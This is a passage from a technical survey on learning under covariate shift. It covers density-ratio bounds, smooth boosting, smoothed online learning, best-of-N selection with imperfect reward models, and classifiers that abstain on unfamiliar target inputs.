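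*Thumb on the Scale* studies last-layer retraining, which refits only the final linear layer of a trained network. When that layer has few enough parameters relative to the number of examples, it cannot separate the data. It must misclassify some examples, so the weights on the examples affect the result, as they do for the crude spam filter.

Removing examples also changes the learned classifier, because it changes which examples the boundary has to fit. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, discarding part of one class shifted the network's predictions towards the other, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo the shift. They suggest that sub-sampling could replace weighting when the training set is large enough. Rejection sampling likewise removes examples to correct for covariate shift.

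### Two tasks with the same training data

Reweighting can also make a classifier much worse, as in one of the two indistinguishable tasks that Ben David and colleagues describe. In a numerical version of that task, source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and target inputs are uniform between 0.9 and 1. Source inputs between 0.7 and 0.9 have label 0, and all others have label 1. The learner chooses a threshold t and gives label 1 to every input below it.

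In the first task, the target has the same labelling rule as the source, so every target input has label 1. In the second, every target input has label 0.

| Threshold | Source error | Target error, first task | Target error, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.7 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| t = 1 | 20% | 0% | 100% |

Unweighted training picks t = 0.7, which has the lowest source error. Reweighting gives weight 10 to source inputs above 0.9 and weight 0 to the rest, so it picks t = 1. This classifier labels every target input correctly in the first task and incorrectly in the second. The learner cannot distinguish the two tasks, because the labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs it receives look the same in both.

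The second task violates covariate shift because inputs above 0.9 have different labels in the source and the target. Ben David and colleagues fix this by placing these inputs on a fine grid, where the source uses only the odd-numbered points and the target only the even-numbered ones. No input above 0.9 then occurs in both distributions, so one labelling rule can cover both, whatever labels the target has. A method that chooses weights by comparing how many inputs fall into each interval will barely distinguish the two sets of points, and will treat the odd points as if they were target inputs.

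On this grid, any classifier's target errors in the two tasks add to 1. So for any learner and any sample sizes, there is a task in which the target error is at least one half with probability at least one half. Each task has a threshold with low combined error on source and target, so covariate shift and the existence of such a classifier are not enough for learning. A similar construction shows that covariate shift is also not enough when the source and target give nearly the same probability to every interval.

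A finite ratio bound rules out the grid construction, because the source must then produce the even-numbered points too, with their correct labels. How much this helps depends on W. If the source spreads a total probability of 1/W evenly over the even points, the learner needs about 3W source examples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. That is 30 examples for W = 10 but 3 million for W = 1,000,000, and with far fewer the learner still can't tell the two tasks apart. The learner must also know which points are even. If it has to work that out by estimating the ratio on a fine grid, the lower bound from the previous section applies.

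## Targets that change during learning or are chosen by an optimiser

The guarantees so far concern one target distribution, but some procedures involve many. A boosting algorithm trains on a different distribution in every round. In online learning, an opponent may choose a new distribution for every input. Generating many candidates and keeping the one with the highest score also creates a new target distribution. In each case, a bound on the density ratio limits how much harm the change can do.

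### Accurate classifiers and nearby targets

A classifier with source error $\varepsilon$ has error at most $W\varepsilon$ on any target whose density ratio is bounded by $W$, so it does better than random guessing on every target with $W < 1/(2\varepsilon)$. If the source error is 1%, this holds for $W$ below 50. At $W = 50$, half of the target's probability can fall on the classifier's mistakes, so the classifier may do no better than guessing.

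The converse also holds, up to a factor of 2 in W. Suppose that on every target with W at most $1/\varepsilon$, some classifier in a class has error at most $1/2 - \gamma$, where $\gamma > 0$ is its advantage over guessing (unrelated to the transfer exponent from earlier). Then some weighted vote of these classifiers has source error below $\varepsilon$. By the minimax theorem, a single set of voting weights gives an average error of at most $1/2 - \gamma$ on every such target. Let A be the set of inputs on which at least half of the voting weight goes to the wrong answer. If A had source probability $\varepsilon$ or more, then P restricted to A would be a target with W at most $1/\varepsilon$. The average error there would be at least $1/2$, which contradicts the choice of weights.

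The contrapositive of this result is Russell Impagliazzo's 1995 hard-core theorem, which says that if no vote is accurate, then every classifier in the class does little better than chance on some nearby target. *The sample complexity of smooth boosting* (Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues, 2024) states the theorem for circuits. Suppose every circuit of size $s$ gets a function wrong on at least 1% of inputs. Different circuits may fail on different inputs, yet some fixed set, containing a constant fraction of all inputs, is hard for every circuit of size up to order $\gamma^2 s$. Each of these circuits is right on at most a fraction $1/2 + \gamma$ of that set. The theorem covers only smaller circuits because its proof combines many of them into one of size $s$.

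Blanc and colleagues prove that this loss of a factor $\gamma^2$ is unavoidable. They start from the majority function of $k$ bits, for which any rule that reads only half of the bits is wrong on more than 20% of inputs. But on every set that contains a constant fraction of the inputs, some single bit agrees with the majority more than half of the time, with an advantage of order $1/\sqrt{k}$. If $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{k}$, then a rule that reads $\gamma^2 k = 1$ bit has an advantage of order $\gamma$.

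### Smooth boosting

The minimax argument shows that a good vote exists but not how to find it. A boosting algorithm finds one by calling a weak learner, which returns a classifier with advantage at least $\gamma$ on whatever distribution it receives. A smooth booster only ever asks for distributions with a bounded ratio to the original one. Servedio (2003), in *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise*, gives an algorithm of this kind, SmoothBoost, which works on a fixed sample of m labelled examples:

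1. Give every example weight 1 and score 0.
2. Run the weak learner on the examples, with probabilities proportional to their weights.
3. Add 1 to the score of each example that the new classifier gets right and subtract 1 if it gets it wrong. Then subtract a small constant, $\gamma/(2+\gamma)$, from every score.
4. Reset each weight to 1 if the score is negative, and to $(1-\gamma)^{\text{score}/2}$ otherwise.
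5. Repeat from step 2 until the average weight falls below $\varepsilon$, then return the majority vote of all the classifiers.

No weight exceeds 1, and the average weight is at least $\varepsilon$ while the algorithm runs, so each example's probability is at most $1/\varepsilon$ times its share of the training sample. The density ratio relative to the training sample is therefore at most $1/\varepsilon$. When the algorithm stops, the average weight is below $\varepsilon$. Every example that the final vote gets wrong has a negative score and therefore weight 1, so the vote is wrong on less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples.

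Servedio proves that the algorithm stops in fewer than

$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon\gamma^2\sqrt{1-\gamma}}$$

rounds. The proof bounds the total weighted agreement between the weak classifiers and the labels from both sides. By the definition of advantage, it is at least $2\gamma$ times the total weight over all rounds. The rule for shrinking the weights keeps it below $\gamma$ times the total weight plus $2m/(\gamma\sqrt{1-\gamma})$. The total weight is therefore less than $2m/(\gamma^2\sqrt{1-\gamma})$, and every round uses up at least $\varepsilon m$ of it. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the bound is about 4,200 rounds.

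Klivans and Servedio noticed in 1999 that Impagliazzo's proof also contains a smooth booster. The table compares how the bounds on the number of rounds grow, omitting constants, for the same $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$. AdaBoost is the best-known boosting algorithm.

| Algorithm | Rounds grow as | Value | Ratio bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impagliazzo's | $1/(\varepsilon^2\gamma^2)$ | 40,000 | $1/\varepsilon$ |
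| SmoothBoost | $1/(\varepsilon\gamma^2)$ | 2,000 | $1/\varepsilon$ |
| AdaBoost | $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ | 300 | none guaranteed |

AdaBoost needs fewer rounds, but it can concentrate its weight on a few examples, which is a problem if they are mislabelled. Servedio considers a weak learner that tolerates up to 10% corrupted examples and a sample in which 1% are corrupted. If the booster never raises an example above 10 times its original weight, the corrupted examples never exceed 10% of the total weight. If it raises some to 20 times their original weight, they could reach 20%, and the weak learner may fail.

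SmoothBoost also needs the value of $\gamma$ in advance, which an adaptive booster does not. *Optimally-Smooth Adaptive Boosting and Application to Agnostic Learning* (Gavinsky, 2003) describes the first booster that is both smooth and adaptive. In the agnostic case, where no booster can reach arbitrarily small error, its error is within a constant factor of the lowest that boosting can achieve.

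### Fresh examples for every round

A booster can also draw new examples from P in every round and filter them. In the algorithm of Bradley and Schapire, in *FilterBoost*, labels y are −1 or 1, and F(x) is the weighted vote of the classifiers so far, whose sign is the current prediction. The filter accepts a labelled example with probability

$$q(x,y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,yF(x)}}$$

The filter accepts an example with probability $q$, which is at least 1/2 if the current vote is wrong on the example and below 1/2 if it is right. The error of the current vote is therefore at most $2p$, where $p$ is the average of $q$ over $P$. The accepted examples have a density ratio of $q/p \le 1/p$ relative to $P$. While the error is above $\varepsilon$, this ratio stays below $2/\varepsilon$, and the filter needs fewer than $2/\varepsilon$ draws on average to accept one example.

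The filter also indicates when to stop. If it rejects $(2/\varepsilon)\ln(1/\delta)$ examples in a row, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, that is 120 rejections. (The full algorithm uses a smaller $\delta$ for each check, because it makes many.)

Suppose the weak learner needs 1,000 examples per round, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. If the booster knows each classifier's advantage exactly, the worst-case costs are:

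| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | $2\ln 2\,/\,\bigl(\varepsilon\,(1-\sqrt{1-4\gamma^2})\bigr)$ | 1,373 |
| Draws per accepted example | $2/\varepsilon$ | 40 |
| Draws per round | $1{,}000 \times 2/\varepsilon$ | 40,000 |
| Draws in total | product of the above | 55 million |

(The shorter formula for the number of rounds in the same paper, $\ln 2/(2\varepsilon\gamma^2)$, would give 693. Its derivation applies an inequality in the wrong direction, and the result should be twice as large.)

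The early rounds need far fewer draws than this, since the filter accepts half of all draws in the first round. But every draw needs a label, because q depends on y and the filter must check which examples the current vote gets wrong. Under covariate shift, rejection sampling could choose inputs first and label only those it kept.

A booster that reuses one sample needs fewer examples. According to Blanc and colleagues, if the weak learner uses m examples, existing smooth boosters need a sample of order $m/\gamma^2$ to reach a fixed accuracy such as 99%. They show that, for some classes, no learner of any kind can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. If the weak learner works on every distribution, not only smooth ones, a sample of order $m/\gamma$ is enough, though the known method is slow. With $\gamma = 0.1$, these sizes are about 100m and 10m. A weak learner that handles only bounded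 ratios is easier to find, but we can infer less from it about how learnable the class is.

Bradley and Schapire point out that the booster could accept every example and weight it by q instead of filtering. Weighting is more accurate but gives the weak learner a larger training set, so in their experiments they filtered to train the weak classifiers and weighted to measure the classifiers' advantage. The filtering boosters ran more slowly than batch boosters on small datasets but much faster on large ones. FilterBoost can also be used to raise the weak learner to a constant accuracy before a second booster takes over. This can reduce the number of rounds to order $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$, but it makes the final classifier more complicated.

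### Membership queries for DNF formulas

For some classes, a ratio bound makes weak learning possible with known methods. A DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula is an OR of ANDs, such as "spam if it has a link and an unknown sender, or if it mentions a lottery and a fee". Blanc and colleagues note that weak learners for DNF formulas are known for smooth distributions but not for all distributions. Smooth boosting was therefore crucial to Jeffrey Jackson's 1997 algorithm, which learns DNF formulas in polynomial time when P is uniform over all combinations of n yes/no features. The algorithm uses membership queries, which let the learner request the label of any input it constructs.

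The weak classifiers are parities, which check whether the number of "yes" answers among some chosen features is odd. The correlation between a parity and the formula is the probability that they agree minus the probability that they disagree. If the formula has s terms, then on any target some parity has a correlation of at least $1/(2s+1)$ in absolute value. To see why, let r be the target probability that the formula is true. A constant answer, which is the parity of no features, has a correlation of $|1-2r|$ in absolute value. Some term is true with probability at least r/s, and each term is an average of parities with plus or minus signs, so one of those parities has a correlation of at least r/s in absolute value. The larger of these two numbers is at least $1/(2s+1)$ for every r.

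A good parity therefore exists however large W is, but the time needed to find it depends on W. There are $2^n$ parities, too many to try one by one, so the learner instead goes through the features in turn and decides whether to include each one. For each partial choice, it estimates the sum of the squared correlations of all parities that extend it, and drops the choice if the sum is small. The sum over all parities equals the second moment of w, which is at most W, so only about $Ws^2$ partial choices can remain at any stage.

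Each estimate uses pairs of inputs that agree on all the undecided features. Random examples almost never come in such pairs, so the learner needs membership queries. The identity for w turns correlations under Q into averages under P by multiplying each label by w, so each pair contributes a product between $-W^2$ and $W^2$. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a bound on the number of queries that grows as $W^4$. The variance of the product is at most $W^3$, so Bernstein's inequality lowers the bound's growth to $W^3$.

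Smooth boosting keeps W at order $1/\varepsilon$, so by this simple count the queries per round grow as $1/\varepsilon^3$. At W = 20, the count gives 8,000 times as many queries as under the uniform distribution. Without a limit on the ratio, a booster could choose a distribution with W close to $2^n$, which would make the query bound useless.

### An opponent who chooses the inputs

In online learning, the learner learns and is tested over the same T rounds. In each round, an opponent who has seen everything so far picks an input and its label, and the learner predicts the label and then sees the correct one. The learner's regret is the number of mistakes it makes minus the number the best classifier in H would have made on the same sequence.

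No learner can learn even thresholds on a line against an unrestricted opponent. The opponent always picks the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the true threshold and labels it at random. The learner is therefore wrong half of the time, even though some threshold fits every label.

In smoothed online learning, the opponent draws each input from a distribution of its choice, but that distribution's density ratio to a fixed P must be at most $1/\sigma$. The opponent can still choose the labels freely. A spammer who adapts to the filter but cannot control the exact wording of each message might fit this description. For thresholds, the midpoint strategy now fails quickly. After 20 halvings, the interval has probability of about one in a million under P, so with $1/\sigma = 5$ the next input lands in it with probability at most 5 in a million.

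For a class of VC dimension d, some algorithm has expected regret of order

$$\sqrt{T\,d\,\log(T/\sigma)}$$

a result from 2022 that Block and Polyanskiy restate and extend. With T = 10,000, d = 1 and no constants, this is 329 mistakes when $1/\sigma = 5$ and 480 when $1/\sigma$ is a million. In the earlier guarantee for an unchanged source classifier, the same increase in the ratio would have multiplied the bound on target error by 200,000.

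Rejection sampling explains the difference. In any round, the opponent's input could have been produced by applying rejection sampling to n draws from P and using one of the accepted inputs. With $n = (1/\sigma)\ln(T/\delta)$, at least one input is accepted in every round with probability at least $1-\delta$. When this happens, all the opponent's choices, however they respond to the learner, come from a pool of nT independent draws from P. The learner never runs rejection sampling, which is used only in the proof.

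With $1/\sigma = 5$, T = 10,000 and $\delta = 0.05$, the pool contains about 610,000 inputs, and an opponent who keeps halving it runs out after about 19 steps. If $1/\sigma$ is a million, the pool contains about 120 billion inputs, but halving still exhausts it after 37 steps. For general classes, an opponent can keep up such a strategy for a number of steps that is at most about d times the logarithm of the pool size, and regret grows as the square root of the product of T and that number.

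The learner in this setting also sees the correct label after every prediction, so it receives labelled examples from the opponent's distributions. The ratio bound therefore only limits the number of places where the opponent can surprise the learner, and doesn't have to transfer accuracy from P.

### What efficient algorithms pay

The algorithms that achieve the logarithmic bound take too long to run in general. More practical ones rely on an oracle, a procedure that finds the classifier in H with the lowest weighted error on a given dataset. One such algorithm calls the oracle twice per round and has a regret of order $\sqrt{Td\log(T)/\sigma}$, so the ratio is no longer inside the logarithm. For T = 10,000 and d = 1, again without constants:

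| Bound | $1/\sigma = 5$ | $1/\sigma = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | 329 | 401 |
| Two oracle calls per round | 679 | 9,597 |

The last figure is nearly T, so the guarantee is almost empty.

That algorithm sees each input before deciding how to predict, whereas a proper algorithm must commit to a classifier in H beforehand. Block and Polyanskiy analyse a proper algorithm that adds random noise to the past losses and picks the classifier that then looks best, with a single oracle call. They show that its regret grows only as $\sigma^{-1/4}$, rather than the $\sigma^{-1/2}$ of an earlier analysis. At $1/\sigma = 10{,}000$, this factor is 10 instead of 100. Earlier work showed that the regret of efficient algorithms of this type must grow as some power of $1/\sigma$, but it is less clear whether this applies to algorithms that can wait for the input.

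### Opponents with unbounded ratios

It is natural to consider an opponent whose inputs have a little Gaussian noise added, but the density ratio usually has no finite bound if P is also Gaussian. Block and Polyanskiy therefore require an f-divergence between each distribution and P to be at most $1/\sigma$. Their proof replaces exact rejection sampling with an approximate version that discards inputs whose ratio exceeds a cut-off. If the sampled input's distribution is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the opponent's in each round, the approximation adds about $\varepsilon T$ to the regret. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires a larger pool.

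For the chi-squared divergence, the pool grows only as $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{T}$, the added regret is $\sqrt{T}$ and the logarithm of the pool size rises by only a constant factor, so the regret is of the same order as with a bounded ratio. For the KL divergence, the pool grows exponentially in $1/(\varepsilon\sigma)$, and even its logarithm is then large. The best choice of $\varepsilon$ gives a regret of order

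$$T^{2/3}\,(d/\sigma)^{1/3}$$

up to logarithmic factors, and whether this can be improved is an open question. A limit on total variation is no help at all. The opponent can play the midpoint strategy in a fixed fraction of rounds and draw from P in the rest, which forces regret in proportion to T.

Efficient algorithms have higher regret. Against an opponent with bounded chi-squared divergence, the algorithm with two oracle calls has regret of order $T^{2/3}(d/\sigma)^{1/3}$. If only the KL divergence is bounded, its average regret per round shrinks roughly as $1/\log T$, which is too slow to be useful.

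These results assume that P is known. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, report that later work on online learning removed this requirement. They apply the same kind of smoothness to learning from only positive examples, drawn from Q. In the worst case, even half-planes are unlearnable in this setting. Minimising training error also fails, since a classifier that labels everything positive makes no mistakes on the sample. If the learner also has unlabelled inputs from some P, and Q has a density ratio of at most $1/\sigma$ to P, every class of finite VC dimension $d$ becomes learnable from about $d/(\varepsilon\sigma)^2$ examples of each kind. P need not be close to Q, since an even mixture of Q with any other distribution gives a ratio of at most 2.

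Lee and colleagues also allow the weaker condition

$$Q(A) \le \frac{1}{\sigma}\,P(A)^{1/q}$$

for every event A. With q = 1 this is the usual ratio bound, and with q = 2 it follows from a finite second moment, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The price is in the exponent, since the number of examples becomes about $d/(\varepsilon\sigma)^{2q}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $1/\sigma = 5$, that is 10,000d examples for q = 1 and 100 million times d for q = 2.

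### Choosing the best of n

An optimiser that can only choose among random draws is automatically subject to a ratio bound. Suppose a spammer generates n messages from P and sends the one that the filter scores as least like spam. By the earlier argument for samplers, the distribution of the sent message has a density ratio of at most n relative to P. This holds for any selection rule, even if the spammer knows every mistake the filter makes.

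If we keep only the draws that score in the top fraction q, the density ratio is at most 1/q. For any set A, the probability that a kept draw lies in A is the probability that a draw is in both A and the top fraction, divided by q, which is at most P(A)/q. Likewise, picking at random from the best k of n draws gives a density ratio of at most n/k.

A filter with an error of 0.0001 on P therefore has an error of at most 1% on the best of 100 messages. At n = 10,000 the bound reaches 100% and is uninformative. If the messages the filter misclassifies all score higher than the rest, the exact probability of selecting one is $1-(1-0.0001)^n$, which is 0.995% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 10,000. In this case the bound is close to the exact probability until n approaches 10,000.

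The ratio reaches n only at the very top of the ranking. If scores have no ties and a fraction u of draws scores below x, then

$$w(x) = n\,u^{\,n-1}$$

With n = 100, the density ratio is 100 at the top score, 37 at the 99th percentile, and practically zero at the median. Its second moment is $n^2/(2n-1)$, or about n/2. If the score is unrelated to the filter's mistakes, selecting on it does not change the error rate. The danger is greatest when the score comes from the same model that makes the mistakes, because selection then favours that model's overestimates.

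Repeated selection multiplies the density ratios. If a generator learns to imitate exactly the top tenth of its own outputs in each of four rounds, the final density ratio to the original $P$ can be as high as $10^4$.

### Imperfect reward models

Language models often answer a prompt this way. A base model generates N responses, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the response with the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse what happens when the scores are imperfect. Let P be the distribution of the base model's responses to one prompt, let true rewards lie between 0 and R, and let $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}^2$ be the average squared error of the reward model under P. They compare the selected response with a better distribution of responses, whose density ratio to P has second moment C. If N is at least of order C,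 up to a logarithm, the shortfall in true reward is at most a constant times

$$\frac{R\,C\,\ln(R/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}})}{N} + \sqrt{N\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}^2}$$

The first term falls as N grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The second term rises, because selection favours responses that the reward model overrates. The second term follows from the ratio bound. Selection has a density ratio of at most N, so the ratio's second moment is also at most N, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average scoring error of the selected response by $\sqrt{N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}^2}$.

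The second term can reflect real error. Suppose the reward model overrates a fraction 1/N of responses by $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}$ each and is otherwise exact. The average squared error is exactly $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}^2$, and best-of-N draws at least one of these responses about 63% of the time. If rewards are either right or wrong, though, the ratio bound can be much tighter. For example, an error rate of 0.0001 corresponds to $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}} = 0.01$. At N = 100, the square-root term is then 10%, while the ratio bound gives 1%.

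With the best choice of N, the shortfall shrinks as $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}^{2/3}$, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot do better in general. The limit for all methods is of order $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}$. For $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}} = 0.001$, ignoring the other factors, the best-of-N shortfall is 0.01 and the limit is 0.001. The gap closes if the density ratio of the better distribution to P is at most W. The first term then becomes $R\,e^{-N/W}$, where $e^{-N/W}$ also bounds the probability that rejection sampling accepts none of N draws. An N of order $W\ln(R/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}})$ is then enough to bring the shortfall to order $\sqrt{W}\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}$, up to a logarithmic factor. With R = 1 and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}} = 0.001$, N is about 7W, ignoring constants.

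Best-of-N uses one number both to search for good responses and to limit the ratio, so a longer search always allows a larger ratio. Huang and colleagues separate the two. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, gives a response with score $\hat r$ the weight

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

with $\lambda$ set so that the weights average 1 under P, and then uses rejection sampling to pick a response in proportion to these weights. The ratio is at most of order $R/\beta$ however many responses the base model generates, so the guarantee does not weaken as N grows. With the right $\beta$ it reaches the limit for all methods, but that $\beta$ depends on C and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}$, which are usually unknown. The more common penalty on KL divergence makes the weights exponential in $\hat r/\beta$, and the ratio can then be exponentially large too.

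They tested both methods with four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on GSM8K compared with the base model's own responses. Phi-3-Mini is a small language model, and GSM8K is a set of elementary-school mathematics problems.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
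| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.9 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |

With the weakest reward model, picking the highest-scoring of N = 8,192 responses gave lower accuracy than not selecting at all. Accuracy rose with N at first and then fell, while the reward model's scores for the selected responses stayed high. With the two largest reward models, best-of-N still improved accuracy by 12% or more at N = 8,192.

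The comparison favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues report its results for the best $\beta$ but fix N at 8,192 for best-of-N. Even so, many of the differences across their three benchmarks were not statistically significant, which they suspect is due to the tasks. When every answer is either right or wrong, the ideal distribution is the base model's distribution restricted to correct answers. Its density ratio is constant on those answers, so W and C are equal, and in theory best-of-N with a well-chosen N should already be close to optimal.

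## What can be guaranteed without a bounded ratio

Choosing the best of n draws keeps the density ratio at most n. Most other targets have no such limit, so guarantees based on W are vacuous for them. A learner can still guarantee something if it may decline to label some inputs or refuse the target altogether, or if it has labelled target examples and the target splits into simple pieces.

### How the bound is lost

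The simplest case of an unbounded ratio is a target with inputs that the source never produces. Suppose a tenth of the mail on the personal computer is in Portuguese, and the corporate mailbox has none. W is then infinite, and corporate mail may give no information about which Portuguese messages are spam. If two rules in H agree on all other mail but give every Portuguese message opposite labels, any filter has an error of at least 5% under at least one of them. Unlabelled target messages do not help, because their distribution is the same under both rules.

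A restrictive class can sometimes make up for the lack of a bounded ratio, as in Hanneke and Kpotufe's example of linear separators on two spheres, but only if the source covers enough directions. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, consider separators through the origin of a plane. The source contains only a point u and its opposite −u, and the target adds a second pair, v and −v. The labels of u and −u don't determine those of v and −v, so for any classifier, some separator that fits the source disagrees with it on at least a quarter of the target.

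The ratio can also be finite but too large to use. If the features are independent under both distributions, the ratio for an input is the product of the ratios for its features. Suppose each of 100 yes/no features is "yes" for 50% of source inputs and 55% of target inputs. Each feature's ratio is at most 1.1, so W is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. With 1,000 features, W is about 2.5 × 10⁴¹.

Only an input with 100 yeses reaches the ratio of 13,800. The second moment is 1.01 per feature and 2.7 overall, so importance weighting still works. Importance weighting stops working when the shifts are somewhat larger. For normal distributions with standard deviation 1, a shift of 0.3 in each of 100 features is equivalent to the earlier shift of 3 in a single feature, so W is infinite and the second moment is e⁹, or about 8,100. A million source examples have an effective sample size of about 120, although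 the total variation distance on any one feature is only 0.12.

For simple rules, the product overstates the difficulty. If the true rule and the classifier each depend on only three of the yes/no features, then whether they disagree on an input depends on at most six. The target error is then at most 1.1⁶, or about 1.8, times the source error.

A change in the labelling rule is a separate problem, because it can happen even when P = Q and W = 1. Weighting changes how much each source example counts, but the examples keep their old labels. In one of the two indistinguishable tasks described earlier, weighting made the classifier worse.

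### Classifiers that may abstain

Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors introduced PQ learning in 2020. The learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and returns a classifier that answers 0, 1 or ⊥, where ⊥ means that it abstains. For any P and Q and any true rule f in H, the classifier must satisfy two conditions with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}\bigl[h(x) \neq f(x) \text{ and } h(x) \neq \bot\bigr] \le \varepsilon, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim P}\bigl[h(x) = \bot\bigr] \le \varepsilon$$

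The learner must make few mistakes on the target and rarely abstain on the source. The limit on source abstentions prevents it from avoiding mistakes by always abstaining. A limit on target abstentions would be more useful, but no learner can guarantee one, because the target may consist entirely of inputs unlike anything in the source.

A classifier that rarely abstains on the source also rarely abstains on a target close to it. Kalai and Kanade note that the abstention rate on the target is at most the source rate plus the total variation distance. It is also at most W times the source rate, by the definition of W. In the two-region spam example, where the total variation distance is 0.4 and W = 5, a source rate of 1% gives a limit of 41% from the first bound and 5% from the second.

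Goldwasser and co-authors' algorithm, Rejectron, looks for rival explanations of the source data. For a finite class, a simplified version works as follows:

1. Choose a classifier c that fits all the source examples.
2. Look for another classifier that also fits them all but disagrees with c on more than $\varepsilon/2$ of the target sample, not counting inputs already rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which it disagrees with c, and return to step 2.
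4. Otherwise stop. Abstain on rejected inputs and use c on the rest.

The true rule f also fits the source examples, so when the search stops, f disagrees with c on at most $\varepsilon/2$ of the target sample outside the rejected region. The search has fewer than $2/\varepsilon$ rounds because each one removes more than $\varepsilon/2$ of the target sample. Since c and all its rivals agree on the source examples, the rejected region contains none of them. A large enough source sample therefore guarantees that the region has little source probability.

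With 1,000 classifiers and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, there are at most 39 rivals. A union bound over all combinations of c and its rivals then gives about 5,600 labelled source examples and 45,000 unlabelled target inputs. Using a source classifier unchanged took 991 labelled examples when W = 5. The 5,600 examples are enough for any Q, but the classifier may abstain on much of the target. The number of labels grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, because the number of rivals and the accuracy required of the rejected region each add a factor of $1/\varepsilon$.

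### What abstention costs in computation

Finding a rival is computationally hard for many classes, because the rival has to fit the source labels while disagreeing with c on as many target inputs as possible. This amounts to learning from data with many wrong labels. Rejectron therefore relies on a procedure that finds the best classifier in H for any dataset, as agnostic learning requires.

Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, needs only a reliable learner, which handles noise in one direction. A positive reliable learner must keep false positives below $\varepsilon$. Its rate of false negatives must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best rate that any classifier in H achieves without false positives. Slice-and-Dice uses it in this way:

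1. Train a classifier c on the source data.
2. Take the inputs that c labels 0. Build an artificial dataset, half of it source examples with their true labels and half of it target inputs, all labelled 1.
3. Run the positive reliable learner on this dataset and reject the inputs that it labels 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining target inputs until few are left or the learner rejects hardly any of them.
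5. Treat the inputs that c labels 1 in the same way, with the two labels swapped.

The true rule f makes no false positives on the artificial data, because the source examples have f's labels and all the target inputs have label 1. If c is wrong on many of the remaining target inputs, f labels those inputs 1, and the reliable learner must do about as well as f, so it finds a region to reject. If the learner finds almost nothing to reject, c must be right on nearly all the remaining target inputs.

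Each round removes at least a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of the remaining target inputs, so there are at most $(2/\varepsilon)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds, or 120 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Rejections of source inputs add up over the rounds, so each call to the reliable learner must be accurate to about 0.0002.

The example with u and v shows why the algorithm separates the inputs by label first. No line through the origin has both u and −u on one side and both v and −v on the other. But c gives the label 0 to only one point from each pair, and a line can separate those two points.

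Kalai and Kanade also prove the converse, that any PQ learner gives a reliable learner. Given noisy data, their reduction runs the PQ learner with the negative examples as the source and the positive ones, without their labels, as the target. The resulting reliable classifier labels an input 1 if the PQ classifier answers 1 or abstains. The PQ classifier rarely does either on the negative examples, so there are few false positives.

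PQ learning therefore seems to lie between ordinary PAC learning and agnostic learning in difficulty. Parities, the odd-or-even rules from the previous section, are easy for a PQ learner. It abstains on every input that is not a sum (modulo 2) of training inputs, and the training labels determine its answers on the rest. Agnostic learning of parities is believed to be hard, and some cryptographic systems rely on that hardness.

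Conjunctions, such as "has a link and an unknown sender", are very easy to learn without a shift, but an efficient PQ learner for them would give an efficient PAC learner for DNF formulas, which are ORs of conjunctions. Whether such a learner exists has been an open problem since 1984. In a formula with s terms, no term is true on a negative example, and some term is true on at least a fraction 1/s of the positive ones. A reliable learner for conjunctions could therefore find a classifier slightly better than chance, which boosting would turn into an accurate one.

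This comparison is about running time. For all these models, the number of examples needed is polynomial in the VC dimension. Kalai and Kanade expect Slice-and-Dice to be easy to implement with standard classifiers, for example by giving negative examples a large weight to imitate a reliable learner, but their guarantee does not cover such imitations.

### Stopping partway through a task

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to tasks with many steps. The learner imitates an expert, such as a driver. It has complete recordings of the expert's states and actions in a training environment, but only the states from the test environment, as in dashcam footage without the steering commands. The learner returns a policy, which chooses an action in each state, and a rule for when to stop.

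The policy must rarely stop in the training environment. In the test environment, its expected loss before stopping must be close to the expert's over the same steps. Running Rejectron separately at each of T steps would meet both requirements, but the number of recordings needed would grow with T², a factor of 10,000 for 100 steps.

Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, avoids that factor by checking the whole sequence against a small set of validators. For deterministic policies, it finds all the candidates that match every recorded action, then picks one to act and others as validators. The acting policy stops at the first state where a validator would act differently.

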